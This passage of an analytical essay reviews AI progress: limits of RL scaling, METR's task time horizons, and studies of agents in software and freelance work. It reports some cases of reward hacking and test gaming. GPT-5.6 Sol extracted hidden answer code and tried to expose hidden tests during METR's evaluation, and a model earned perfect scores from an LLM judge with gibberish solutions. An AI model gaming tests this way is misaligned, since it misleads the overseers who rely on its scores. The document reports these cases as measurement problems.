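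Ord thought companies could scale up RL so fast because they had started from very little, and that further increases would soon become impractical. That December, on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel quoted Ord's estimate that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more RL compute. Ord reasoned that such a gain took about 100 times more pretraining compute, which outside estimates equate with 1,000 times more thinking. For the same gain, he calculated, RL compute must grow by twice as many factors of ten as thinking, so by six instead of three.

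Epoch AI finds the evidence for these figures thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord measured the slopes from a handful of points. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient at the time of o1, when RL was a small part of the cost of training. Epoch AI points to later research in which an improved RL method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as GRPO, a standard method. That research shows that the slope depends on the method, but it used far less compute than o1 or o3 did, so it doesn't establish the slope at the largest companies.

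Ord also argued that RL helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which customers must pay for every time. Epoch AI agrees but expects the extra cost to be temporary. To solve about 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold over those eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls five- to tenfold each year.

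The most careful public attempt to fit curves to RL compute is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) by Khatri and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They found that a model's success rate R follows an S-shaped curve as compute C increases:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply it improves. With their best method, the researchers could predict the result of a run of 100,000 processor hours from its early stages. Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model reach it sooner.

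This supports the optimists because it makes RL predictable, at least at that scale. But the curve has a ceiling, so more compute eventually stops helping unless the developer improves the method, the base model or the tasks. The researchers also measured success on new problems of the kind the model had practised, mostly in mathematics, so the smooth curve can't show whether the model improved at anything else.

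### One bit per attempt

A more basic objection to RL is that the model does a great deal of work for very little information. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". The model may reason for minutes, but the only feedback it gets is whether its final answer was right. Training then rewards every step of a successful attempt, including the mistaken ones.

Information theory gives an upper limit on how much a pass-or-fail result can teach. If a model succeeds with probability p, one result carries on average

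H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss. A result that the model's past success rate makes nearly certain carries much less.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Bits per token if an attempt takes 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.0000001 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.0000008 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.000005 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.00001 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.0000008 |

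The last row matters for paid work, where a customer may need an agent to succeed more than 99% of the time. At that success rate, a model learns as little from each attempt as one that almost always fails.

Pretraining supplies far more information per token than RL does. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord notes that GPT-4 can produce roughly 100,000 tokens, so identifying one takes about 16 bits if all are equally likely. A model that has already learned a lot can guess most of the next token from the context, so he estimates that it learns about 3 bits at most from each one. That is nearly four million times as much per token as RL supplies when 1% of attempts succeed and each attempt is 100,000 tokens long.

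The 3 bits are also an upper limit, and models may retain much less. Patel calculated in the Karpathy interview that the weights of one version of Meta's Llama 3 hold 0.07 bits per token of training text. But even that is almost 90,000 times what the RL attempt could supply.

The gap widens as tasks get longer. Ord estimated that an attempt at a mathematics problem took more than 10,000 tokens in the days of o1, and that an attempt at a long software task takes perhaps a million. A pass-or-fail result on a month-long project would give the model only one bit of information.

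The returns to more RL compute get worse only if the information gained per unit of compute falls as training goes on. A large gap in information between RL and pretraining is not enough by itself. If RL needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining for every gain, each further tenfold increase would still bring the same benefit. Longer tasks do reduce the information per unit of compute, and only long tasks can fully test executive function.

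### Making better use of each attempt

RL works much better in practice than one would expect from the number of bits it supplies. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which its author describes as speculative, points out that RL can noticeably improve a model in as few as ten rounds of adjustment, while ten rounds in pretraining would achieve almost nothing. It suggests that the few bits RL supplies are all about succeeding at the task. Most of what pretraining teaches, such as the exact wording of a forum comment, has nothing to do with any particular task.

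The post's best evidence is that RL works better than training a model to predict its own successful attempts token by token, as in pretraining, even though that method supplies far more bits from the same attempts. The comparison isn't perfect, because RL also uses failed attempts, which the other method usually discards. Still, it shows that counting bits is a poor way to predict how useful training will be.

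By the same reasoning, RL can do little for a model that is far from able to do the task. It could not teach language from scratch, because that takes too many bits of information. Developers therefore add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns by prediction from examples similar to the behaviour they want, which leaves less for RL to teach. Patel had a believer in scaling make an earlier form of this argument in 2023. Once a model can write a correct 500-line program one time in a hundred, RL can raise the rate to ten in a hundred and then ninety, and the developer can move on to 1,000-line programs.

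Ordering tasks by difficulty in this way, known as a curriculum, keeps the success rate near 50%, where each attempt provides the most information. Raising the success rate from 1% to 50% increases the information per attempt about twelvefold. Playing against an equally strong copy has the same effect, which helps to explain why AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned so well from playing itself. But a curriculum doesn't shorten the attempts. Even at a 50% success rate, an attempt of 100,000 tokens provides 300,000 times less information per token than Ord estimates for pretraining.

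Developers can also reward partial success. A generated game with 20 obstacles could record which ones the player passed, which would provide as many as 20 bits of feedback instead of one. Ord accepts that this could help but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Many real projects also lack obvious milestones. For example, a scientist who has ruled out three explanations may be close to the answer or no closer than before.

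A more ambitious method grades each step of the reasoning. Checking steps by hand would be too slow, so companies have tried using another language model as the judge. Karpathy said that this tends to work for 10 or 20 rounds of training before the model starts producing bad answers that the judge scores highly. In one case, a model appeared to have mastered mathematics because the judge gave perfect scores to solutions that began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". Developers can train the judge to reject that answer, but further training of the model can then produce a different wrong answer that the judge accepts.

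Karpathy would like models to review their attempts as people do, deciding which parts went well and learning from that. Patel similarly argues that an entrepreneur whose first company fails learns a lot from the experience, but very little of it from the fact that it failed. One obstacle is that a model's reflections on the same material are nearly all alike, much as a chatbot asked for jokes keeps telling the same few. A model that trains on too many of these reflections gets worse.

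Karpathy thinks the field needs perhaps three to five more major changes to its algorithms, but he considers the problems tractable and puts capable agents about a decade away. He therefore accepts the second premise if a new training stage counts as a new paradigm, but he doesn't think language models need to be replaced.

### Whether practice transfers

This dispute depends more on how much practice on some tasks helps with others than on bits of information. If it helps a lot, companies need to train models on only a sample of human work. If it hardly helps, they have to prepare models for each task separately, and will always miss the tasks nobody anticipated.

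Patel took companies' spending on separate practice environments as a sign that skills transfer poorly. He rejected the defence that this training is a step towards an automated AI researcher that will then solve the problem of learning, because a company with that plan would not need to teach its models to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides. His 2026 essay describes data companies hiring specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, and lawyers to write realistic securities filings. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to teach, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn one more programming language.

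However, companies would buy the same environments if Amodei is right that RL generalises once the tasks are varied enough. A better test would be whether each new skill takes less data than the last. Transfer is poor if a model needs as much practice in the five-hundredth environment as in the fifth, but Patel's argument fails if it needs only a tenth as much. No company has published these figures.

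Evidence from older systems supports the sceptics, but it is weak evidence about language models because those systems, like AlphaStar, had learned nothing outside their games. Ord notes that DeepMind hoped its Atari agents would use what they had learned in one game to play another, but training on one usually made learning the next harder. DeepMind's superhuman Go program could not have played noughts and crosses against a child. Training language models on code, however, has also improved their reasoning in ordinary language, as Patel mentioned in 2023.

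Ord hypothesises that RL gives models depth in the subjects companies choose but little breadth. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that their makers discovered only after the public tried them, and he expects fewer such surprises from RL. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* adds that pretraining may not generalise far either. The pretraining data covers so many subjects that almost any question resembles something in it.

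RL could also reward the wrong habit. In his post on bits, Patel uses this idea to explain why models that are world-class at programming contests still leave obvious bugs in larger projects. He says a model can solve a practice problem by matching it to a familiar pattern or by stepping back to think about the best approach. Both methods earn the same reward when they work, but the model tries pattern-matching much more often, so RL reinforces it and the other method disappears. Longer and more varied tasks might reverse this, because pattern-matching would fail more often, but Patel doubts that they will.

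Fable 5's play in the fan-made Pokémon game and Opus 5's results on Ning's private puzzles suggest that the models' skills partly transfer to unfamiliar material. Both models did worse there than on familiar material but still had some success. But nobody outside Anthropic can trace either result to a particular kind of training.

### Unpublished methods

Nobody outside the AI companies can say exactly what "current methods" are. When Karpathy criticized RL, he added that the companies are closed and may already be doing something else. In 2023 a researcher at one of them told Patel that he missed reading papers in the evening, because nothing worth reading was published any more. Patel assumed that learning what he did not know would make him expect AGI sooner.

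This makes it hard to test the claim that current methods are enough. Suppose a company releases an agent that plans well for weeks. The company might have used more RL on longer tasks, or it might have found a way for models to learn from reviewing their own work, which is one of the changes Karpathy thinks are missing. The second would be a new paradigm in the smallest sense, but outsiders could not tell from the agent's scores which had happened. So continued progress is better evidence that AI companies can supply missing abilities than that they can do so without new ideas.

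## Extrapolating the length of tasks that agents complete

Outsiders can't see how AI companies train their models, but they can measure what the models do. A forecaster can extend a trend in those measurements without knowing what produced it. The best-known trend of this kind, from METR, is in the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete, where length is the time a task takes a skilled person. Many forecasts of AGI by about 2030 rely on this trend.

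### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method, which has four steps:

1. METR collects tasks that software can score automatically. There were 170 in the original set. One of the shortest, at three seconds, asks which of four files is a shell script. A task of about an hour asks for a program that converts data from one format to another, with the rules to be worked out from examples. An eight-hour task asks for a thirtyfold increase in the speed of a tool for testing trading strategies.
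2. Professionals with about five years' experience in programming, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary one.
3. An agent attempts each task about eight times, and METR counts each run as a success or a failure.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's probability of success for a task of any length.

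The formula for the curve is

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the length of the task. METR finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The value of β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives two points on one such curve. On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Since σ(x) is 0.8 when x is ln 4, β is ln 4/ln(289/27), or about 0.58. On this curve, Opus 4.5's chance of completing a task that takes a person an hour is σ(0.58 × ln(289/60)), or about 71%.

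The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. METR's page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A task must also be a single, connected piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks rather than as one thousand-hour task.

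### Doubling times, and the end of the scale

GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of about two seconds in 2019, and o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days between those years, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) recalculated the trend using a new, larger set of 228 tasks.

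| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row is the same in both columns partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. The rows lead to very different forecasts, since a horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold. Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. On the larger set of tasks, the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

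Agents have since reached the limit of what METR can measure reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" that spring. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the agent fails, and it has few tasks that are long enough. In January, 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those, and the lengths of the rest were estimates.

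The confidence interval for the length of tasks that Opus 4.6 can complete runs from about 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. He quotes METR's David Rein, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

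Few people who work with the measurements doubt that the horizon rose fast, and the uncertainty is mostly about how high it is now. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, revises a forecast she had published. In January she expected the best horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours. By early March she thought this was much too low, though she did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. She guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year on software tasks like METR's, if anybody could measure it.

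Cheating also makes time horizons hard to measure. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it made intermediate submissions containing code that would reveal the hidden tests. METR found that the result depended heavily on how it detected such attempts and whether it counted them as successes, counted them as failures or discarded them, so a single figure for Sol's horizon would mean little.

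By September METR was testing Claude Opus 5.5 on five hard tasks instead, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget and a set of conceptual arguments to judge (METR, 2026). In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

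A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings above 16 hours. Starting from spring 2026, those doublings would take about ten months at the fastest rate in the table and 22 months at the slowest. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for month-long software tasks was mid-2029, more than a year later than either rate implies.

Neither rate is sure to last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted slower growth from 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets and they could no longer expand it so quickly. Ord similarly argued that RL had grown fast because it started from very little.

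### Why small gains in reliability could matter so much

An exponential rise in task length does not require an equally dramatic change in the model. As in the earlier example of a 300-step job, an agent that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to one half gives the number of steps the agent completes half the time:

n = ln 0.5/ln p

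| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising an agent's success rate on each step from 99% to 99.9% makes mistakes ten times rarer, so the agent can complete tasks ten times as long. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. On this account, an agent could go from hour-long tasks to week-long tasks just by making fewer mistakes, without gaining any new ability. This explanation is attractive to anyone who denies the second premise of the argument from Pokémon, that scale and ordinary engineering will not supply what agents lack.

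In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested part of this idea by measuring how long a model could carry out a plan it was given. They gave the model a list that matched words with numbers and told it, turn by turn, which words' numbers to add to a running total. Small models that were nearly perfect on a single turn still went wrong sooner than large ones. A benchmark of single questions would have shown hardly any benefit from the larger models, even though they stayed accurate for much longer.

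But the steps were not independent. Accuracy fell as the task went on, only partly because the context grew longer. When the researchers put more mistakes into the record of earlier turns, the model made more mistakes on the next turn. Training the model to reason before answering fixed this, at least on this simple task, but making it larger did not. o3 was also a reasoning model, yet in Pokémon it still relied on its earlier mistakes rather than the screen for hundreds of steps, so the fix may not carry over to tasks where an agent has to establish the facts itself.

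### Testing a constant failure rate

Ord turned the idea of independent steps into a model of METR's results in 2025. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time, its success rate decays like a radioactive material, and its 50% horizon h is the half-life:

p = 0.5^(t/h)

This model is appealing because the 50% horizon, h, determines every other horizon. The agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of length h × ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32h. Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, so its 80% horizon should be 93 minutes, but METR's curve gave 27 minutes.

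The same two measurements show how the whole curve differs from the prediction.

| Task length | Success predicted by a constant failure rate | Success on METR's curve for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 87% | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 3% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 failed short tasks more often than the model predicts. It also appears to do better than predicted on very long tasks, but METR had so few of these that the last row is little more than an extrapolation of the curve.

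Some of the misfit could be noise. The confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, and if the true value were 110, Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from 27. Errors in the human completion times would also make the curve look flatter than it is. But Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across the models they tested, whereas a constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter. For most models the misfit is smaller than for Opus 4.5, but in the same direction.

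It also can't come from models making more mistakes after they've already made some. Success rates would then fall faster as tasks get longer, and the measured curves fall too slowly to fit that explanation.

A better explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how well they suit the model. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If the agent had an independent 50% chance of success on each run of the tasks near the horizon, it would have got the same result in all six runs on only about 3% of them. In the extreme case, an agent that always completed half the tasks at every length and never completed the others would have a flat curve.

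This weakens the simple argument from compounding. When an agent fails the same task six times out of six, the cause is unlikely to be a random slip, and slightly more care on each step may not help. The agent lacks some skill, knowledge or approach that the task requires. People who think current models have real gaps can point to these tasks, including the short ones. The measurements don't show how large a change filling those gaps would take, and later models have completed many tasks that earlier ones always failed.

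### Why a good programmer could not finish a children's game

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour on software tasks when it was lost in Mt. Moon. Keen players take about 26 hours to finish Pokémon Red, but the obstacles that stopped the model take up only a small part of that time, so METR's trend may not explain its failure. Opus 4.6 had a coding horizon of about 12 hours, yet it spent months on the boulder puzzles in Victory Road, which are also a small part of the game.

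The horizons come from software tasks, and an agent can have a very different horizon for other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons on other benchmarks, including science questions, mathematics contests, self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Models had horizons of roughly one to several hours in coding, mathematics and science. On tests of visual computer use, where the agent must look at a screen and decide where to click, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. They were growing at a similar rate to those in the other domains, though self-driving improved more slowly. METR had weaker data for many of these benchmarks than for its own tasks, and it often had to estimate how long the tasks would take people.

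Playing Pokémon from screenshots is much more like visual computer use than like programming. If the 2025 gap between the two held for Opus 4.6, its 12 hours on coding tasks would correspond to 7 to 18 minutes on visual computer tasks. This is only a rough illustration, because the gap may have changed since then and playing a game differs from using office software.

If two horizons grow at the same rate, the shorter one trails the longer by a fixed delay. A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about two years if horizons double every four months. On this reading, bad play at Pokémon in early 2025 showed how far vision and spatial reasoning lagged behind coding, but gave little reason to expect that they would take decades to catch up. Progress in self-driving has been slower, so some abilities may take longer than this estimate suggests.

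The failures resembled those in Pokémon in some ways. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 from late 2023 and 32 by o1, a reasoning model from 2024. GPT-4 failed by repeating actions that did not work in 12 of its runs, and o1 in 2. But o1 abandoned the task too early in 16 of its runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. Viewers of the Claude stream described a similar change between the early models and Opus 4.7. The two sets of failures are not directly comparable, because o1's came on harder tasks, but they suggest that models were getting better at noticing failure in programming too.

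### Whether a 50% success rate is too low a bar

When Mythos Preview reached the end of METR's chart in May 2026, many people took it as a sign that AGI was near. Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that few employers would keep a worker who failed half of their assignments. He considers unreliability the main problem with generative AI, and a chart of 50% success does not address it. He also denied that the model had outgrown the test, arguing that many of METR's tasks are still too hard for it at 80% success, and even more are at 95%.

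METR replies that the required success rate hardly affects the trend. In the original study, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, it is two to two and a half doublings behind, so agents would reach a given task length at 80% success about 13 to 17 months after reaching it at 50%, or six to eight months after at the faster recent rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at four hours, which is longer than the 50% horizon of any model METR had measured a year earlier.

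The reply is convincing for an 80% success rate. Marcus is right that there are no data for the much higher rates that dependable work often needs. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones would distort the result. It expects the trend at higher success rates to be similar, but it infers this from two rates that are fairly close together. For Opus 4.5, the 99% horizon would be about seven seconds on the fitted curve and about four minutes under Ord's model. Neither figure is credible, and the difference between them shows how little we can infer from the measurements about very reliable work.

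How much unreliability matters also depends on the job. When answers are easy to check, as they often are in programming, an agent that succeeds half the time can be very useful, because somebody can discard the failures. Retrying is of limited help, though. GPT-5 failed all six attempts at a third of the tasks, and would probably have failed a seventh.

Marcus also makes a more basic objection in *The latest AI scaling graph*, a 2025 essay with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. The essay praises the care that went into METR's tasks but rejects measuring their difficulty by the time people need, because some tasks that are quick for people are hard for models, and vice versa. The GPT-5 results support this objection for individual tasks. Across the whole set, however, human time predicts success well. In the original study, it accounted for about 83% of the variation in models' average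 success rates between tasks of different lengths.

The measured horizon also depends heavily on whose time METR uses. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of human testers is very small and biased. A check by METR gives this some support. On a few repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. The maintainers were faster largely because of what they had learned on the job. If the same ratio applied generally, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to roughly one to three hours of work by somebody who knows the project.

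### Whether the trend leads to AGI

A trend in software tasks can continue for years without producing an AI that does nearly all cognitive work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, written soon after METR's first results, complained that readers had taken those results as confirmation of AGI within five years. It argued that the study provides little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

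Kwa and colleagues point out that their forecast concerns a one-month horizon on software, which is a weaker claim than forecasting a "1-month AGI". The AI researcher Richard Ngo had earlier defined that as an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month to do a task. Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because new employees often begin to be useful around then, so an AI that could manage a month-long task might be able to learn a job's context as a person does. But METR's tasks come with all the necessary information, so completing a long one would not show that an agent had learned an unfamiliar workplace.

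The tasks are also tidier than most work. They have a definite goal, software can score them, and the agent does not have to deal with other people. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works or whether a resource is limited. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at about the same rate on messier and less messy tasks, and the researchers found no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This is the best reply to the objection that the tasks are too tidy, though software could score even the messiest of them.

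Longer tasks make this harder to avoid. According to a forum comment in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, most tasks of more than 16 hours are not fully self-contained. Over a week, a programmer usually has to ask what a customer wants, wait for a colleague or decide that the original plan was wrong. METR would lose automatic scoring if it kept these steps in its tasks, but without them it would be testing something people rarely do.

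The November update included some work of the second kind. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. RL works best where software can check the answer, so judgement should improve more slowly than coding, though a single set of results can't show how fast it is improving. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticises claims about AI, told MIT Technology Review that the results did not surprise him and that a fuller understanding would take much more work. The gap may be wider still in actual use, since Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

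Kwa and colleagues note that people can work on a problem for years, so a system that matched them at everything might have an infinite time horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so a forecaster who uses the trend to date AGI has to either treat some finite length, such as a month or a year, as good enough, or assume that growth will become faster than exponential. METR found that a plain exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

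The trend's main weakness as evidence in the dispute over paradigms is that it does not separate old methods from new ones. It already includes the switch to reasoning models, so even if it continued, that would not show that AGI can do without another new training stage. Marcus credits much of the recent progress to tools around the models, such as programs that run and check a model's code, and sees this as support for combining neural networks with symbolic methods. Anyone who extrapolates the trend assumes that improvements in both training and tools will keep arriving as often as before.

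## How agents perform in paid work and research

Software can score METR's tasks, but in most paid work a maintainer, client or colleague decides whether the result is good enough, and the worker often has to find out what that person wants. Studies of software companies, freelance projects and AI research show whether agents have the same trouble there as in Pokémon.

### Speed in software work

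Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that got lost in Mt. Moon, was also one of the main tools in an experiment on programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), a METR study, had 16 developers complete 246 tasks from mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a random draw decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

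The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

That result applies to the tools of early 2025. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first experiment took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new developers took 4% less. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, since the confidence intervals for the change in time run from −38% to +9% and from −15% to +9%.

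METR considers the new data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put off others. Some developers ran several agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI than the figures show, but that the experiment is very weak evidence of how much.

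Surveys give larger estimates. In METR's May 2026 survey (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Looking back, respondents thought AI had already raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025, around the time when the developers in the first experiment were slower with AI and didn't notice. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about that experiment.

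### Code that people will accept

An agent can also produce code that passes its tests but nobody wants. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects, a program decides whether an agent has solved a problem by running tests on its code. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI-written solutions as they would any contribution, without telling them who or what had written each one. The solutions came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

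Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also showed them 47 human-written solutions that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Some of the rejected solutions did not fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

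This is good evidence that test scores overstate how useful an agent's first attempt is. It is weaker evidence about what the models can do, because each agent had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the work. METR says it is not claiming a limit on the models' ability, and it expects better prompts to fix many of the problems. It also found weak signs that the maintainers' acceptance rate was improving more slowly than test scores, but these disappeared when it counted only models that were the best available when they were released.

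OpenAI points out that a project's tests may also reject a correct solution because they were written to check one particular change. When METR looked for valid solutions among those that had failed, it found one for only 1 of 27 problems.

### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the adoption of these tools across a whole company. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year with the help of AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to shared code, which a colleague usually reviews before they are merged. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

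| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer roughly doubled, but AI did not necessarily cause all of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and accounted for other changes that month by using coworkers whose AI use had not changed. By their preferred estimate, AI had raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Two other methods gave average effects of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

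The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have reached the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes the company had to undo didn't rise. But the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company coped largely by letting AI review the code.

Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first used AI, and the rest of the gain came over the following months. The later gain may reflect people learning to work with the tools, but Anthropic also released three better models during the same period, and He and colleagues could not separate the two effects. When they tested a month in which no new model came out, they found an apparent jump as large as those for the real releases.

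The gain also varied with the age of the code. In repositories (collections of code) created since 2022, adopting AI raised output by about 44%. In older ones, the estimated gain was 12%, which was not statistically significant. This fits the slowdown that Becker and colleagues found in mature projects, where much of what a developer needs to know may not be written down. But the newer repositories also used more modern programming languages and tools, which may suit the models better.

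He and colleagues think their estimates are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because few companies offer such favourable conditions. They also can't tell how much the added code was worth.

### Freelance projects

A freelance project avoids some of these complications, because the client only has to accept or reject the finished work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 such projects for *Remote Labor Index*, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio production, games and data analysis. Each has a written brief, the necessary files, and a professional's finished work. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

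An agent receives the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, October 2025 | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, October 2025 | 2.1% |
| Manus, the best agent of October 2025 | 2.5% |
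| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

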